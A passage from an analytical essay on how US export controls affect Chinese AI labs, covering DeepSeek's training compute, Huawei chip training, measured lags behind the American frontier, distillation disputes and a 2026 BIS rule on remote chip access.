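| Operations | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 11.5 |
| Chip-hours | 30.8 million | 2.8 million | 11.1 |

Llama took 11.5 times as many operations and 11.1 times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek's model, so both runs got about the same number of operations from each chip-hour. Nearly all of DeepSeek's saving therefore came from its method, mostly from using a mixture-of-experts model. Its impressive tuning and 8-bit arithmetic made up for slow links between chips and the extra work of sending tokens to experts, but only brought it level with Meta in operations per chip-hour. The comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's advantage, because Meta chose a dense model for its stability in training, not to save compute.

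The extra training that turned V3 into R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek released in January 2025, cost even less. DeepSeek later put the cost at $294,000, for 147,000 chip-hours on H800s, about 5% of V3's chip time. Part of the saving came from the reinforcement learning method. Many earlier methods train a second model to judge the first model's attempts. DeepSeek instead had the model attempt each problem several times and compared each attempt with the group's average, so it didn't need the second model.

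DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. The largest version has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on more than 32 trillion tokens. By the short formula, its pre-training took at least 9.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or 2.9 times V3's total. That is growth of about 2.2x a year, well below the 4x assumed for the leader in the lag calculations. This rough estimate suggests that DeepSeek's pre-training runs grew slowly in this period.

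On short texts, V4 does more arithmetic per token than V3 because it has more active parameters, but it is more efficient on long texts. DeepSeek reports that at a length of a million tokens, V4 needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the key-value cache that its predecessor V3.2 needed. V4 compresses its stored data about earlier text before searching it, so it stores less and makes fewer comparisons. The smaller cache helps China a lot, because the country is short of high-bandwidth memory.

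At launch, DeepSeek said that a shortage of high-end computing power still limited how many requests the large version of V4 could handle, and that it expected to cut prices when Huawei's Ascend 950 systems shipped later in the year. The hardware used to train V4 is less clear. In February 2026, Reuters quoted an unnamed senior American official as saying that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which export controls bar from China. If that is right, V4 is poor evidence of what developers can do without the best hardware.

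### Training on Huawei's chips

Huawei has trained large models on its own Ascend chips at utilisation similar to Nvidia's, but other developers have found this much harder. In August 2025, DeepSeek delayed a new model after failing to train it on Huawei chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). Government officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use the chips. The Financial Times reported that Huawei sent engineers to help, and that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference. In January 2026, Z.AI (also called Zhipu) announced that it had trained an image generator entirely on Ascend, but the model was far smaller than leading language models.

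Unreliable chips are less of a problem for inference than for training, because a failed machine affects only the requests it is handling. In training, thousands of chips have to finish each step together, so one failure can stop them all. If each chip failed once in five years, a run on 8,192 chips would stop about every five hours. If each recovery took half an hour, the run would lose about 9% of its time, or about 19% if the chips failed twice as often.

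More Chinese developers are now trying to train models on domestic chips. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship model on Huawei chips, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, says the next generation of its Qwen models is training on in-house chips, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. In *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Lin quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, who calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in the same article that the real benchmark will be how good Chinese models are when developers train them fully on domestic chips. In the record up to late 2026, no leading Chinese language model had clearly been trained that way.

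Even a successful run would not solve the supply problem. Hindustan Times reports that the Chinese memory maker CXMT has started producing HBM3, a type of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but that only a fifth of its output is usable. The bank UBS expects domestic companies to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. That share could rise because foreign chips stop arriving, even if domestic production doesn't grow.

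### The measured lag

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. The leading developers of open models, whose parameters anyone can download, are now mostly Chinese. Epoch AI's tracking shows that open models have trailed the best models of any kind by about four months since January 2026.

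Government testers have found similar or somewhat longer lags. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates a lag of four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks, the kind of ability that worried Patel. In May 2026 CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind.

| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Chinese models and the American frontier | 7 months on average |
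| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open models and the overall frontier | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Performance on cybersecurity tasks | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and the American frontier | about 8 months |
| Hindustan Times, late 2026 | Chinese developers and their American rivals | around 6 months |

These figures measure different things, so the drop from seven months to four doesn't prove that China is catching up. But none of them shows the lag growing steadily, as it should have if tuning were the only source of software gains. A lag of several months is also far shorter than the 5.6 years implied by a sixfold hardware gap if software could improve only through tuning.

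The lag is also shorter than the other view predicts. Shared algorithmic progress of threefold a year implied a lag of 16 months, about twice the longest recent figure in the table. At that pace, a six-month lag would mean a gap in effective compute of only about 2x. Concentrating chips in a few laboratories explains some of the difference, and faster algorithmic progress could explain more.

The tests may also make Chinese models look closer to American models than they are. Developers can train for well-known benchmarks, and outsiders can't test the models that American companies keep to themselves, as Anthropic did with Mythos. A prediction Elon Musk made in June 2026 will soon provide another check. He said a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable, then the most advanced American model on offer, in early 2027. Tang Jie, who runs Z.AI, replied that it "won't take that long".

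### Rented chips, smuggled chips and other companies' answers

The lag would be better evidence about software if Chinese developers had been limited to the chips the controls allowed. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Hindustan Times. ChinaTalk's figures put the combined share higher, at a little over half. If China lost both sources, about 45% of its supply by the first estimate, the hardware gap would widen by a factor of at least 1.8, about as much as in the rough projection for all of 2026.

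Remote access probably mattered more for the best models than its share of the total suggests. A developer that rents abroad can get thousands of recent Nvidia chips in one place, which a large training run needs. Chinese law requires sensitive data to stay in the country, so companies had to train some specialised models at home, but they could still train general ones abroad.

Stockpiled chips also helped Chinese developers. According to ZDNet Korea, DeepSeek had bought many Nvidia chips before the controls and trained its models on them in China. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are also believed to hold large stocks. Stockpiles delay the effect of controls, so a short lag three years after October 2023 could mean that software made up for missing chips, or just that the stockpiles had not run out.

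Distillation makes the record even harder to interpret. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.AI and other Chinese developers, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot has denied that the performance of its Kimi K3 model came from distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports chip controls, so it has a reason to stress the problem.

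Two hundred million exchanges is not much text by the standards of pre-training. If each one contained 1,000 tokens, the total would be 200 billion, about 1.4% of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training data. That can't replace a large pre-training run, but it could still be very valuable in post-training, where a small number of good worked answers can teach a model how to reason or write code. Chan makes the same distinction when he says that efforts against distillation will mainly affect the smaller releases between flagship models.

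Companies also seem to differ in how much they rely on distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 16 million exchanges, but attributed only about 150,000 of those to DeepSeek. This gives little support to the idea that DeepSeek's efficiency came mainly from Claude, though Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected, and DeepSeek may have used other companies' models.

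### Whether scarcity caused the savings

The export controls clearly influenced some of DeepSeek's engineering. For example, DeepSeek limited how many machines each token could use to solve a problem the controls had created.

The much larger saving from mixture-of-experts models fits the claim less well, since Google developed them with plenty of chips. American companies have also made comparable savings without export controls forcing them to, such as GPT-5's roughly fivefold saving over Grok 4.

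Amodei estimated what DeepSeek's V3 should have cost to train. He assumed that the cost of a given capability falls about fourfold a year and that V3 was about a factor of two behind American models from a year earlier, so it should have cost about an eighth as much as they did. He said Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's model from 2024, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so V3's $5.6 million was roughly in line with the existing trend. He didn't publish Anthropic's exact costs, and the factor of two was his own guess.

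The timing also fits the claim poorly. In July 2024, after 21 months of controls, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer that the best Chinese developers still needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed half of the gap to model design and training, and half to less efficient use of data. DeepSeek had caught up considerably by the end of the year, so scarcity may have taken time to have an effect. But catching up using known methods is easier than inventing better ones, and stockpiled chips had eased the shortage.

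Some results from 2026 are more favourable to the critics of the controls. V4's small cache saves the kind of memory that China lacks. Z.AI says that a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models with two to three trillion. If independent tests confirm this, the design would save a lot of memory, though a model with fewer parameters doesn't necessarily take less compute to train. These results suggest that scarcity can influence which savings researchers look for, but they don't show that researchers find savings faster than they would have with more chips.

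### The November 2026 rule as a cleaner test

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out the new rule, which is meant to make it harder for restricted companies to train advanced models on American chips. Suppliers need a licence to provide such chips to a data centre that they know will give a Chinese company significant computing power. If a centre starts doing so after it has the chips, its owner or operator needs a licence. BIS will decide case by case, and it exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

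"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores 989.4 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold is about 758 H100s. Switching to 8-bit numbers doesn't change the score, because the speed doubles while the bit length halves.

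A developer that stayed just below the threshold could still train a fairly large model. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training would take about five months on 750 H100s. At the same speed per chip, V4's would take at least 14 months, so the rule makes training the next flagship model much harder than repeating an old one. BIS counts linked data centres together if they share computing resources or workloads. A company might rent small amounts from several unconnected centres for inference or separate experiments, but it couldn't easily combine them for one large training run.

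The first reports of the rule's effects come mostly from unnamed people. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, in November 2026. One person told Reuters that it missed that date partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. The same person said the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule can't explain much of the original delay, since it took effect only a week before Reuters reported that the model was late.

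Moonshot is more exposed because it rents the chips it trains on and prefers overseas providers. It released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. A person with knowledge of its operations said the company expects the interval between major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas access, and that chips available in China couldn't make up the difference. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then arrive around mid-2027. Moonshot has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia and is looking for computing power in Europe.

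Longer intervals between releases would increase the average lag even if every new model were as close to the frontier as the last. A developer's newest model is three months old on average if the developer releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one a year, so moving to the slower schedule would add three months to the average lag.

Larger companies have said similar things on the record. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow, and Wu said that Alibaba's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. These companies have other income and large stocks of chips, but smaller developers need to release new models regularly to attract investors, so a long delay could threaten their survival. Companies that only build applications have noticed little change, because few of them train their own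 models.

The rule is a better test than earlier controls because it cuts off one source of chips at a known date and affects some developers much more than others. Triolo says Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while other developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and domestic chips. Z.AI and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend chips. If Moonshot falls behind DeepSeek in 2027 after keeping pace with it before, lost compute is a likely reason. If Moonshot keeps its six-month schedule and stays as close to the American frontier as before, better methods will have made up for much of the loss, provided it hasn't found chips elsewhere.

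It will probably look for them. Chinese companies may be able to rent through middlemen in Japan or Kazakhstan, the H200s in Hong Kong could enter the mainland if Beijing allows it, and BIS may grant some licences. The rule's legal basis is also questionable, because WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to extend its authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the bill.

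The campaign against distillation is happening at the same time, which makes it hard to tell whether a lack of chips or a lack of training data caused a delay. Chan's distinction can partly separate these causes. Trouble with distillation should affect small updates first, while a chip shortage should first affect the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a smaller update, in the same month that it missed its date for GLM-5.5. That pattern would suggest a chip shortage, but the person who described the delay blamed it partly on trouble with distillation. Moonshot has reportedly begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead.
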